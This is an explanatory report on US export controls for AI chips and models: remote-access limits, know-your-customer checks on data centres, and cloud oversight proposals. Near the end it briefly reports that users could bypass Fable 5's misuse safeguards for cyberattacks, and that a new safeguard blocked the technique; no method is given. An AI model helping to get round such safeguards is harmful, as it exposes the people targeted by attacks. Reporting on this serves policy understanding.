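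A customer with 757 H100s could still match the training run of DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, in about five months. DeepSeek reported that the run took about 2.79 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s but slower connections to other chips. 757 H100s provide 18,168 chip-hours a day. The limit therefore prevents the largest training runs at any one unlicensed site, but it still allows customers to train models that were competitive two years ago.

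TPP is also a rate, and the threshold doesn't specify a time period. As written, a customer could use 757 H100s continuously for five years without triggering the control, while a customer with access to 758 for a week would trigger it, despite getting only about 1/260 as much computing.

The limit is nevertheless low by the standards of earlier US rules, at 45% of the 26.9 million TPP a year that the Diffusion Rule let each buyer receive without a licence. The comparison is loose because the old allowance covered new hardware and reset every January (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025). A buyer could have accumulated about 5,100 H100s in three years, whereas the new limit applies to access at any one time and does not reset.

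BIS has also become stricter since May 2025, when it issued guidance telling exporters to look harder at data centres above 10 megawatts. Exceeding the new limit with H100s takes 95 eight-chip servers, which draw about one megawatt before cooling.

### A customer who arrives after the chips

Suppose a Portuguese company buys 2,000 H100s from a US supplier in January 2027. The company says it will rent them to European firms and gives the supplier its records of customer checks. The supplier finds nothing wrong and ships the chips without a licence.

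The supplier must still send a notice with the goods. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the notice must explain that using the chips to provide companies from restricted countries with computing power above the limit will require a licence, and that whoever uses or transfers the chips for that purpose must obtain it.

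In June the Portuguese company rents 500 chips to a games studio in Singapore whose ultimate parent is in Shenzhen. The rental gives a restricted-country company access to 7,916,000 TPP, which is below the limit. In September a Dutch start-up asks for 300 chips to train a model for a client in Beijing. These would add 4,749,600 TPP, bringing the total to 12,665,600.

If BIS counts all such customers together, the Portuguese company needs a licence before it opens the Dutch account. The change of use counts as an in-country transfer even though no chip has moved and neither customer is in China. BIS holds the company that has the chips responsible, even if somebody else imported them.

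The company could apply and wait for an answer, or it could offer the Dutch start-up 257 chips instead, which would keep the total at 757. It could also open the account without applying, and neither the US supplier nor BIS would see this.

The supplier did nothing wrong in January if it did not know about these plans, but it must look again at each new order. If the Portuguese company opens the account and then orders another 500 chips, the supplier would be shipping to a data centre that exceeds the limit. The control depends on where the chips are going, so the order would appear to need a licence even if all 500 were for a hospital in Porto.

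### Existing operators and recommendation systems

Some data centres were already renting large amounts of computing power to restricted-country companies when the rule came out. To continue, they must obtain a licence within 90 days of 19 November, by 17 February 2027. A pending application is not enough. Because a review can take 90 days, even an operator that applied on the first day might not get an answer in time.

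Operators may also find it hard to tell whether the deadline applies to them, because it covers those that provide a "significant" amount of computing power and the rule does not define "significant". A&O Shearman think it reasonable to expect that anything above 12 million TPP qualifies, but an operator just below that figure cannot be sure that it is exempt.

The new deadline seems to end the reprieve that BIS gave existing data centres in May 2026, at least for those with large customers from restricted countries. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) had warned in June that BIS might change its position.

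A data centre can provide any amount of computing power for one exempt use, "commercial recommender systems", which rank, filter or suggest products, services or content for users. An online shop might use one to choose which shoes to show a customer, and a social media company might use one to order a video feed. The exemption presumably exists because these systems are valuable to Chinese internet companies and pose little military risk.

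The exemption covers only systems that companies design and use solely for the exempt purpose, and that cannot generate text, images, audio, video or software. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) interprets the exemption as excluding any system that incorporates a generative model. A shop that uses a language model to interpret searches before ranking the results might therefore lose the exemption.

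To rely on the exemption, the hardware supplier must report to BIS the customer, the amount of computing power and the checks it made. The report is useful, but chips used to rank videos can also train a chatbot, and the supplier cannot tell how they are being used. Katten also found that the rule's text and preamble contradict each other. The text exempts recommender systems, but the preamble says that operators serving them may continue for 90 days and then need a licence. Katten recommends confirming that the exemption is available before relying on it.

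### What "for an entity" meant in 2023

BIS claims that some rentals already needed a licence under the 2023 headquarters test, section 744.23(a)(3). It reads the test's words "for an entity" as covering a data centre where a company from a restricted country uses more than half of the computing power.

This older test has no minimum size, so it can give a different answer from the 12 million limit. Suppose that each of these data centres has H100s and one Chinese customer:

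| Chips at the site | Chips the customer uses | More than 12 million TPP? | More than half the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | No (1.9 million) | Yes (60%) |
| 1,000 | 900 | Yes (14.2 million) | Yes (90%) |
| 2,000 | 800 | Yes (12.7 million) | No (40%) |
| 20,000 | 757 | No (12.0 million, rounded up) | No (4%) |

The smallest site may even face the strictest review. BIS considers applications under the new control case by case, but it generally presumes denial when a sale is for a company from a restricted country. If BIS applies that presumption to majority users, an operator renting out 120 chips could expect a refusal, while one renting out 800 would get a case-by-case review.

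BIS's reading has some merit. The regulation covers chips "for" a restricted-country company, which is broader than chips sent "to" one. If a Singapore shell company buys servers with a Chinese group's money and on its instructions, the servers are for the Chinese group in any ordinary sense. The same is arguably true if a developer builds a data centre for a single Chinese tenant that has already agreed to rent all of it.

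But BIS's own statements make it hard to believe that the phrase "for an entity" always covered renting. BIS introduced the phrase in an October 2023 document, and said in the same document that it was still evaluating a response to rented infrastructure. It would have had little reason to keep evaluating a response to the largest Chinese rentals if it had just imposed a licence requirement on them. Mondaq concluded from BIS's statement that the chip rules of the time were not meant to cover renting and could not be read to do so.

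The 50% figure is a further difficulty because an exporter in 2024 could not have worked it out from the words "for an entity". The exporter could have inferred that it should worry about a data centre built for one Chinese customer, but not that a customer with 45% of the computing power was acceptable and one with 55% was not. Even in June 2026, after BIS had restated the requirement, Greenberg Traurig explained it in terms of the company receiving the chips and did not mention remote users.

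National Law Review objects that BIS has made the prohibition retroactive. BIS would reply that it has only explained an existing rule. US courts sometimes accept an agency's reading of its own regulation, but under *Kisor v. Wilkie*, a 2019 Supreme Court decision, they do so only if the regulation is genuinely ambiguous, and they can refuse if the reading would unfairly surprise the people it affects. A company that relied on years of contrary advice would have a good argument that it was unfairly surprised.

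BIS therefore has a reasonable case against a buyer that acts as a front, but a much weaker one against a seller whose customer later rented 55% of a shared data centre to a Chinese firm.

The companies involved have to decide what to do before any court rules. Voluntary disclosure, which BIS advises, usually reduces the penalty, but it also gives BIS evidence of conduct that may have been legal. Katten recommends speaking to a lawyer before disclosing.

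### Whether BIS can regulate access

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items, but it does not mention remote access. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority to impose every part of the new rule, and the answer probably depends on which part a company challenges.

BIS has a strong legal basis for setting conditions on remote use when it licenses a new shipment of chips. It has long restricted goods based on the buyer's intended use, and its conditions for H200 sales to China, set out in the Federal Register (2026), already include controls on remote users. A foreign company that objects to such a condition can decline to buy the chips.

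The law is less clear when an operator changes its customers after delivery. BIS relies on its definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change of end use. The Portuguese company could answer that its use has not changed, because it bought the chips to rent out and is still doing so. BIS would say that the relevant use is training a model for a client in Beijing. Both descriptions are accurate, and the statute does not settle which one matters.

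The 90-day deadline has the weakest legal basis. An operator that signed a Chinese customer in 2025 and continues on the same terms exports nothing. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition the operator would break by continuing without a licence. BIS may not need such a prohibition to get operators to comply, because an operator that misses the deadline could face restrictions on future exports, as A&O Shearman explains. Those restrictions would matter to an operator that expects to replace its chips every few years.

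The rule is harder to challenge in court because the 2018 Act exempts most of BIS's work from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that normally makes US agencies consult the public before issuing a rule and lets companies sue over arbitrary rules. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the Commerce Department cited the 2018 Act when it issued the rule without prior notice and comment. A challenger would have to argue that BIS had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, or wait for a penalty and contest that. If a judge considered BIS's powers, the agency could not expect the judge to defer to its reading of the Act, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that courts must interpret statutes for themselves.

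Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), and BIS can amend it in response. The rule remains in force in the meantime. BIS could fairly easily fix the word "significant" and the contradiction over recommender systems.

Congress could remove most of the doubt about BIS's powers by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to the activities that BIS can regulate, license and punish. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, and a bipartisan group of senators introduced a companion bill. The Act had not become law as of mid-November, according to WilmerHale.

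BIS itself had argued for the bill, apparently because it believed it needed the new power. That fits poorly with the claim that the largest rentals had needed a licence since 2023, and an opponent would certainly quote it in court. It does not prove that BIS lacked authority, since agencies also ask Congress to confirm powers they think they already have.

If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lawmakers could also use the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes proposed language for that bill, taken from a revised AI OVERWATCH Act, that would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. The Republican speaker of the House and the Democratic leader have both supported adding chip restrictions to the defence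 bill, but that does not commit them to this wording.

A ban of that kind would be stricter than the November rule, which lets BIS approve large rentals case by case and mostly does not restrict those below 12 million TPP. Neither bill would necessarily settle whether a data centre broke the law by renting most of its chips to a Chinese company in 2024.

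## Checking who the customer is

Whether a chip sale or a rental needs a US licence often depends on who the customer is, who owns it and whom it serves. BIS cannot investigate every order, so it expects the seller to find out. Exporters, like bankers, call this a know-your-customer (KYC) check.

### How a check works

The seller first collects the customer's legal name, registration number, address, directors and intended use of the chips, and checks the names against US lists of restricted parties. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that it search the Entity List, the Treasury's sanctions lists and BIS's lists of denied persons, unverified parties and military end users.

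A company founded last month won't be on any of these lists, even if someone who is on them set it up, so the seller also has to trace its ownership. The seller identifies the customer's owners, then their owners, and so on, until it reaches individuals or a company with no parent. Shareholdings alone can mislead the seller about who controls a company, because an investor with 20% of the shares may have the right to appoint most of the directors.

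The seller then compares the order with the customer's known business. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags* lists more than two dozen warning signs, such as a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. A similar sign for AI chips might be a trading firm that orders 300 servers but has no data centre to put them in. The guidance also lists buyers who decline routine installation, offer cash for something that companies normally finance, or give a freight forwarder as the final destination.

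A seller that finds a red flag must ask about it and then look at all the information again. If the customer has a good explanation, the seller can go ahead. If doubts remain, the seller should either drop the sale or send BIS everything it knows, usually in a licence application. A seller that ships anyway risks a finding that it had "knowledge" of a violation.

The seller keeps a record of what it asked and learned, normally for five years, and repeats the check when something changes. A request for repairs can be a reason to check again, for example if someone has altered the equipment for a more advanced use since delivery. A new customer whose senior managers also work for a company on the Entity List can be another reason.

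The main weakness of this procedure is that if a sale raises no red flags, the seller has no duty to verify what the customer says unless a specific rule requires it. The seller can repeat the customer's statements in its own export documents. A competent smuggler therefore tries to avoid raising red flags.

The seller must not deliberately avoid learning of red flags, which exporters call self-blinding. If a manager told sales staff never to discuss where the servers were going, the instruction would not protect the company, and BIS would usually count it against the company when setting a penalty. BIS can also treat what one employee knows as the company's knowledge. If a salesperson in Singapore hears that the buyer has promised the servers to a firm in Shanghai, the company cannot defend itself by saying that its compliance office in California never heard about it.

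### Who checks whom

Each company in the chain checks the next one, and the duties differ from link to link.

| Company | Whom it checks | What BIS expects |
|---|---|---|
| Chip fabricator | The chip's designer | A vetting form for certain designers, and quarterly reports |
| Chip designer or server builder | Its direct buyers | Inquiries about red flags and, for a foreign data centre, evidence of that data centre's own checks |
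| Distributor or reseller | The next buyer | The same, even if the reseller is a foreign company |
| Foreign data centre | Its rental customers | Checks for owners or controllers in restricted countries |
| US data centre | Its rental customers | No general identity check, but a licence may be necessary to help train models for certain weapons or military intelligence uses |

BIS introduced the fabricators' procedure in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The questions in the vetting form are meant to catch companies that use a foreign factory to get round the chip controls. CustomsMobile reproduces the form in *Authorized Integrated Circuit Designer Know Your Customer (KYC) Vetting Form*.

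One red flag for fabricators is a company from a restricted country ordering a chip for a product that will contain high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that AI chips use) and more than 50 billion transistors. The fabricator can estimate the transistor count by multiplying the transistor density of its manufacturing process by the chip's area. At 130 million transistors per square millimetre, a chip of 400 square millimetres would have 52 billion. This method tends to overstate the count, so the fabricator may then use the design file to get a more accurate one.

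Ownership checks became more demanding in September 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) issued its Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed companies. A seller that knew its customer had a listed owner had to find out how much that owner held or, if it could not, obtain any licence the owner's listing would require. MassPoint's *New BIS "Affiliates Rule"* (2025) notes that sellers also had to look into smaller stakes if the facts suggested a listed company was in control. BIS suspended the red-flag duty on listed owners in November 2025. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, so sellers should assume the duty applies again unless BIS has extended the suspension.

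### What the remote access rule added

A server builder used to have to check only the data centre. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS now requires "robust due diligence" from data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters. Under a note to the new control, quoted in National Law Review, the exporter is expected to be able to show BIS the data centre's own know-your-customer checks, including those on direct and indirect ownership or control by anyone in a restricted country. BIS wants to prevent companies from escaping the rule by restructuring or spinning off a subsidiary.

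Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) noted in February that the Trump administration had already been imposing many of the AI Diffusion Rule's know-your-customer requirements case by case and through agreements with other governments. The November rule applies a version of these requirements to every foreign data centre that buys the chips.

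If the data centre refuses to answer, or cannot, then under the note this is "a red flag that presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'" unless the seller resolves it before shipping. Both of the lawyers' readings are therefore partly right. BIS does not blacklist the data centre. The seller can still apply for a licence, and another supplier that gets better answers can sell without one.

Arithmetic should sometimes be enough to resolve the flag. If a hospital group's data centre will have 500 H100s after the delivery and no links to other sites, its total of 7,916,000 TPP is below the 12 million limit whoever uses the chips. A data centre with 5,000 H100s is over the limit, so its operator will have to tell the supplier something about its customers. The rule's standard is "sufficient information", so one supplier may accept a description of the data centre's procedures while another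 insists on a list of customers and their owners.

The ownership check is also broader than the licence requirement. A data centre has to look for any ownership by people in restricted countries, but it needs a licence only for customers that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in one. Suppose an investor living in Shanghai is the sole direct owner of a software company in Toronto. The data centre should find her when it checks, but she is not a parent company, so the Toronto firm may still be an unrestricted customer. Holland & Knight think the note uses "ultimate parent" broadly, to cover control as well as ownership. If that is right, BIS might treat Shanghai as the firm's real headquarters if she runs it from there.

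A data centre has its own reason to check its customers. The control on changes of use applies to whoever has the chips, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out, so an operator that buys second-hand servers and rents them out needs to know its customers just as much as one that bought from Nvidia.

### Cloud companies as supervisors

Egan and Heim (2023) proposed using cloud companies in this way before the rule existed, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They modelled their scheme on banking, an approach Microsoft had also suggested. They opposed a complete ban on Chinese access to US cloud services, arguing that it would push customers towards Chinese suppliers.

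Under the proposal, the provider would collect the usual company documents and the name, birth date, nationality, home address and identity number of each beneficial owner, meaning each person who ultimately owns or controls the customer. The US Treasury's definition, which the proposal cites, covers anyone who owns at least 25% of a company or exercises substantial control over it. The provider would report high-risk customers to the government. Possible signs of high risk include money from an unclear source, directors with strong links to a country of concern, large flows of data to such a country, and orders far bigger than a leading model would need.

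Egan and Heim would apply the full check only to customers whose total computing reached the amount used to train the largest models of the time, such as GPT-4. Providers would monitor customers approaching this threshold, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of it. Training GPT-4 is commonly estimated to have taken about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A customer using 10,000 H100s at 40% of their peak speed performs about 3.4 × 10²³ operations a day, so it would trigger the first warning after about 29 days, the second after 47 and the full check after 59.

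The November rule's limit is much lower. A customer with 757 H100s, the most the rule allows without a licence, would take more than two years to reach Egan and Heim's threshold. They expected their scheme to affect only a few customers of a few large providers, but BIS's limit also affects fairly small data centres. BIS's method has the advantage that an operator knows beforehand how many chips it will rent out, whereas it would learn a customer's total computing only as the customer uses it.

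*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) went further and proposed four roles for cloud companies. They would protect models and data from theft, keep records of who used how much computing, verify customers' identities and some facts about their work, and enforce rules by refusing or withdrawing service. The paper compares them to airlines, which keep passenger records, check identities and can deny boarding.

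Heim and colleagues think a cloud company can probably use billing and basic technical data to tell a large training run from the everyday running of a finished model, and to estimate how much computing power the training run used. The company can't tell from this information what data the customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. A customer might one day prove such things through confidential computing, in which hardware protects data even from the machine's operator, but this needs more research.

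Keeping records is the easiest of these roles to impose, since most of the data already exists. Enforcement is harder to justify, because a provider that can shut down a customer on suspicion may do so wrongly, and may also compete with that customer in selling AI models. Providers would need clear grounds for a shutdown, and customers would need a way to appeal.

AI companies that run their own data centres have no outside provider to check them. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to internal use. That would prevent an obvious evasion, but the company would still be supervising itself.

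### The unfinished proposal of 2024

On 29 January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed an identity check for cloud customers. The proposal's legal basis was two executive orders. President Trump signed the first in January 2021 to deal with foreign hackers' use of US servers, and President Biden signed the second, on AI, in 2023.

According to National Law Review, the proposal had three parts. US companies that rent out computing infrastructure would have to run a written customer identification programme. The department could restrict access for particular foreign people or countries. Providers and their foreign resellers would also have to report foreign customers known to be training large models that might help with cyberattacks.

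The identification programme would have applied far more widely than anything in Egan and Heim's paper. According to *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024), providers would have to check current customers as well as new ones and confirm their beneficial owners, so many companies would have to collect more information than before. BIS also wanted foreign resellers to run such programmes, because customers could otherwise stay anonymous by buying through them. The 2021 order required limits on outside access to the information that providers collected (Justia, 2024).

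The department took comments until 29 April 2024 but appears never to have finished the rule. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, lists it as not finalised in the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. However, the archive collected the text in March 2025, and the entry carries a warning that it may be out of date. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on model training. He left his own 2021 order in place at that time, so the department could still complete the identification programme.

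This leaves a gap inside the United States, where the November rule does not apply. An operator in Texas has no specific federal duty to find out who owns a new customer, however many chips it rents out. It will probably ask some questions anyway, if only to make sure the customer can pay. But it could still violate sanctions or other US controls by serving a customer that can.

### How much the checks can catch

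Avellar and Grunewald assessed four ways to strengthen the present system and rated how reliably each would detect a violation. The ratings are judgements that no one has tested in practice. They rate a method "medium" if it gives meaningful assurance but a sophisticated opponent could evade it, and "low" if a moderately resourced opponent could defeat it alone.

| Method | Effectiveness | Main weakness |
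|---|---|---|
| Enhanced KYC checks | Medium | Ownership data may be incomplete or out of date |
| Audits of KYC checks | Medium | The seller decides which customers to report |
| Comparing declared use with line of business | Low | A front company can have a plausible business |
| Audits of computing capacity supplied | Medium | Customers can divide work among providers |

The enhanced check would apply to high-risk orders. The exporter, an approved auditor or a commercial screening service would search company records for hidden owners, and the exporter would then certify to BIS that it had resolved any red flags. This search works well before a sale but cannot show what happens afterwards. The quality of company records also varies greatly between countries, and a determined buyer will set up its holding companies where the records are poorest.

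Audits would reveal whether the exporter had made the checks. BIS could require a report on every customer that bought more than a certain number of chips in a year, and software could compare the reports with licences and shipping records to find customers that the exporter had left out. Audits are probably the most useful of the four ideas, because they address a seller's temptation not to check customers closely. They would work less well for servers shipped directly between two foreign countries, because those shipments don't appear in US export filings.

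Comparing a customer's declared use with its business is easy and can expose careless buyers. A seller would have reason to question a biology laboratory that suddenly wanted thousands of chips. But almost any technology company can now give a believable reason for needing AI chips, so a seller learns less from the comparison than it would if a bakery ordered lasers.

In an audit of computing capacity, the provider would calculate each customer's use from its logs and bills and report the results twice a year. The formula is:

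Operations = peak rate × share of peak achieved × seconds × number of chips

For a customer that uses 1,000 H100s for 120 days at 40% of their peak rate, this gives:

989.5 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 10,368,000 × 1,000 ≈ 4.1 × 10²⁴

Avellar and Grunewald designed this audit before the November rule, which limits access at any one time, not total access. To check compliance, an auditor would need to use the same logs to find the largest number of chips that restricted-country customers had access to at once.

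### A rental request from Dublin

Suppose a data centre company in Norway receives a request to rent 1,000 H100s for 120 days. The customer is an Irish start-up with six employees that wants to build software for translating videos. The data centre company has no customers from restricted countries.

The start-up is on no US list. The Irish company register shows a single shareholder, a holding company in the Cayman Islands, so the operator asks for the holding company's own list of shareholders. The founder, who lives in Dublin, has 45%, a fund in Luxembourg has 30%, and a Hong Kong company has 25%. A group in Shenzhen owns all of the Hong Kong company and provided 60% of the fund's money. Its total economic stake is:

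25% + (60% × 30%) = 43%

The founder's share is slightly larger, and on these figures the start-up has no majority owner. But the operator also asks for the shareholders' agreement, which lets the Hong Kong company appoint three of the five directors. If control is enough to make a company a parent, the start-up's ultimate parent is in Shenzhen. The request would amount to 15,832,000 TPP, so the operator would need a licence.

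The operator next checks whether the start-up can afford the rental. Renting 1,000 chips for 120 days takes 2.88 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.76 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. The start-up's sales last year were $400,000. When the operator asks how the start-up will pay, the founder says that the Hong Kong shareholder is lending the money and that the finished model will go into a video app run by the group in Shenzhen.

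Legal 500 advises asking who ultimately benefits from the computing, because the rule also covers customers that train models for companies from restricted countries. The operator would therefore need a licence for this rental even if the founder owned the whole start-up.

It can apply to BIS, turn the customer away, or offer up to 757 chips. If it offers the smaller number, it should record the ownership chart, the agreement, the founder's answers and its reasons. It should check again if the start-up asks for more chips or changes its owners, or if another customer from a restricted country arrives.

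The start-up could also split its order, renting 500 chips from the Norwegian company and 500 from a competitor in Sweden. Even with a thorough check, neither operator would find out about the other rental unless the start-up mentioned it.

### How far banking is a guide

Banks have dealt with similar problems for decades. Egan and Heim describe how US law requires banks to identify customers and their beneficial owners, examine risky ones more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to a unit of the Treasury. Congress also made it a crime to split deposits to avoid the reports on cash transactions above $10,000, after customers began doing so, much as an AI developer might split its rentals.

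Experience with banks also suggests that rules for checking customers do little unless they are enforced. US authorities barely enforced the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, although customers also became more evasive.

A bank has more of the information it needs to spot misuse than a cloud company does. It knows the amount, date and recipient of each payment, and a suspicious payment often looks unusual in itself. A cloud company can count chip-hours, but a model for translating videos and a model for guiding drones may use the chips in much the same way. Identity checks can therefore confirm who a customer is without showing what it is making. Some dangerous models, including certain biology models, also need too little computing to reach a threshold.

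The authorities also learn less from exporters' suspicions than from banks'. A bank has to report suspicious activity, but BIS's guidance allows a worried exporter to drop the sale without reporting it. The customer can then try another supplier that doesn't know about the first one's doubts. Requiring exporters to report refused orders would help and would add fairly little work, since they have already checked the customer.

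Cloud companies could also warn each other about customers. Egan and Heim worried that US competition law might prevent this, but noted that the authorities had already accepted information-sharing about cyber threats. They suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest. In the case of the Irish start-up, the companies would have to compare owners as well as customers, because the Shenzhen group could send a different start-up to Sweden.

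The cost of checking depends more on the number of customers than on the number of chips, which puts small providers at a disadvantage. Suppose each check costs $500. A data centre with 1,000 H100s, 400 customers and annual revenue of $12 million would spend $200,000, or about 1.7% of revenue. One with 100 times the revenue but only ten times as many customers would spend about 0.17%. A broad rule would affect many small companies. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), a response to the Commerce Department's proposal, says most of the group's members are small or medium-sized.

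LexisNexis Risk Solutions estimated that complying with rules on financial crime cost banks $40.7 billion in the United States in 2022 and $274.1 billion worldwide. The company sells compliance services, and banks have far more customers than AI data centres do, so the figures are a poor guide to what cloud companies would pay. A high threshold keeps the cost down. But under the November rule, a data centre big enough to exceed the limit must check even its smaller customers, because their use may count towards the total.

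Privacy is a more serious problem for data centres than for banks in one respect, because a bank reports its suspicions to the government, while a data centre must now pass customer information to a hardware supplier. The supplier may sell to those customers' rivals or have its own cloud business, and a customer list can reveal who is preparing to train a large model. If the information includes owners' names and addresses, European operators also need a lawful basis under data protection rules to send it abroad. An independent auditor could examine the records and tell the supplier only whether the data centre had passed, if BIS accepted this as "sufficient information".

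Banks and data centres both struggle to identify who owns shell companies. Egan and Heim hoped that a US requirement for companies to report their beneficial owners, due to begin in January 2024, would help. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so a data centre abroad cannot rely on US government records to identify the owner of a customer registered in Delaware.

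Banks also have an international standard. The Group of Seven (G7) countries founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989, and its 40 recommendations include rules on identifying customers. Governments write these recommendations into their own laws, and assessors from other countries review how well each government has done it. FATF names countries with serious failings, and banks elsewhere then check customers from those countries more closely. A separate network, the Egmont Group, connects 166 national financial intelligence units that share information about suspected crimes.

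Nothing similar exists for AI computing. Egan and Heim proposed an intergovernmental body that would share information about risks and align standards. At present, a Malaysian data centre may get different questions from each of its suppliers, and there is no agreed standard for whether its answers are good enough. BIS judges other countries' controls when it reviews licences for places such as Malaysia, but it applies its own criteria. No other government reviews how well the United States checks the customers of data centres in Texas.

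FATF's example suggests that governments could improve customer checks without first creating an inspectorate. Its recommendations are not a treaty and it cannot fine a bank, but it has influence because its members agreed on what a proper check involves, let others examine their performance, and control access to financial markets that other countries want to use. The United States and its partners have comparable influence over advanced chips, but they have not agreed on what data centre operators should ask their customers.

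## Controlling access to models

A company that cannot buy or rent enough chips to train a strong model may still be able to use one that someone else trained, either by running a copy of the weights or by sending questions to a hosted model. US export law deals mainly with the transfer of items, so it fits copies of weights much better than hosted access.

### Exporting a copy of the weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 contained the first US export control written specifically for model weights, under the code 4E091. According to Mondaq, the control covered the weights of any unpublished model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A training run of that size would take about 70 million chip-hours on H100s at 40% of their peak rate and cost $140 million at $2 per chip-hour.

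A developer could not avoid the control by training abroad. As written, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) also required a licence for foreign-made weights if the data centre that produced them used controlled chips, and for fine-tuned or compressed versions of those weights. Companies from the 18 allied countries could receive weights without a licence, even at a site in another country, if the site met certain BIS security guidelines and was not in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. For example, a French company could have kept a copy at a compliant site in Brazil, but not in China.

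Weights are much easier to move than chips. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, fills one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit connection can transfer in about 13 minutes without customs officers seeing anything. The control therefore depended on developers wanting to comply and keeping thieves out.

Published weights fell outside 4E091, in line with the EAR's general exclusion of published material. Requiring a licence to send weights to one recipient would achieve little when everyone else could download the same file. BIS also judged that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks at the time. *The Open Weight Paradox* objects that the control therefore applied only to a narrow class of models. This is correct, but that class included the models a rival would most want to copy, as long as the best unpublished models were well ahead of the published ones.

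Morrison Foerster reports that BIS removed 4E091 in November 2026 without ever having enforced it, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. Unpublished weights can still count as "technology" under the EAR, and BIS could require a licence for a particular model by writing to its developer.

### The restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

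Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model. This included access by any foreign person anywhere, even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Commerce gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), and the Miami Herald reported that the department threatened criminal and civil penalties.

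The reported concern was that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) complained that the letter gave no specific details, and argued that other models on the market could do everything the government's evidence showed. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's side, citing David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who said that officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused.

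Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, because it could not tell quickly which of its users were foreign nationals. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* explains why checking nationality is hard for an online service. Users sign up with an email address and are not asked for their nationality, and they can disguise their location with a cheap commercial tool. Under the order, an American could also ask a question and forward the answer to a foreigner.

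On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It did not mention Fable 5. So for a few days, some organisations could use Mythos 5, while the public could not use Fable 5, which had more safeguards. This makes some sense if the government trusted the partners but not the safeguards.

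Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had added a safeguard that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, at the price of also blocking more harmless requests. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company committed itself to:

- giving the government early access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards;
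- telling officials quickly about serious misuse and ways round the safeguards;
- providing staff and computing power for joint research;
- working towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Lutnick described the exchange in similar terms. None of the commitments assured foreign customers that they would keep their access. Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of US organisations and was still discussing its international partners with the government.

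### OpenAI and the allies

The government soon had a say in a competitor's release too. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. OpenAI seems to have agreed without being sent a letter, perhaps because it had just seen Anthropic receive one. It gave the government the participants' names and described the limit as a short-term step towards a wider release within weeks.

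In mid-July CNBC reported that the White House had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models. Until then, Anthropic had chosen the members of its Glasswing programme, and OpenAI had chosen the members of Daybreak, a similar programme. A White House official told CNBC that the White House did not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Both accounts could be true if officials suggested names and the AI companies chose not to object.

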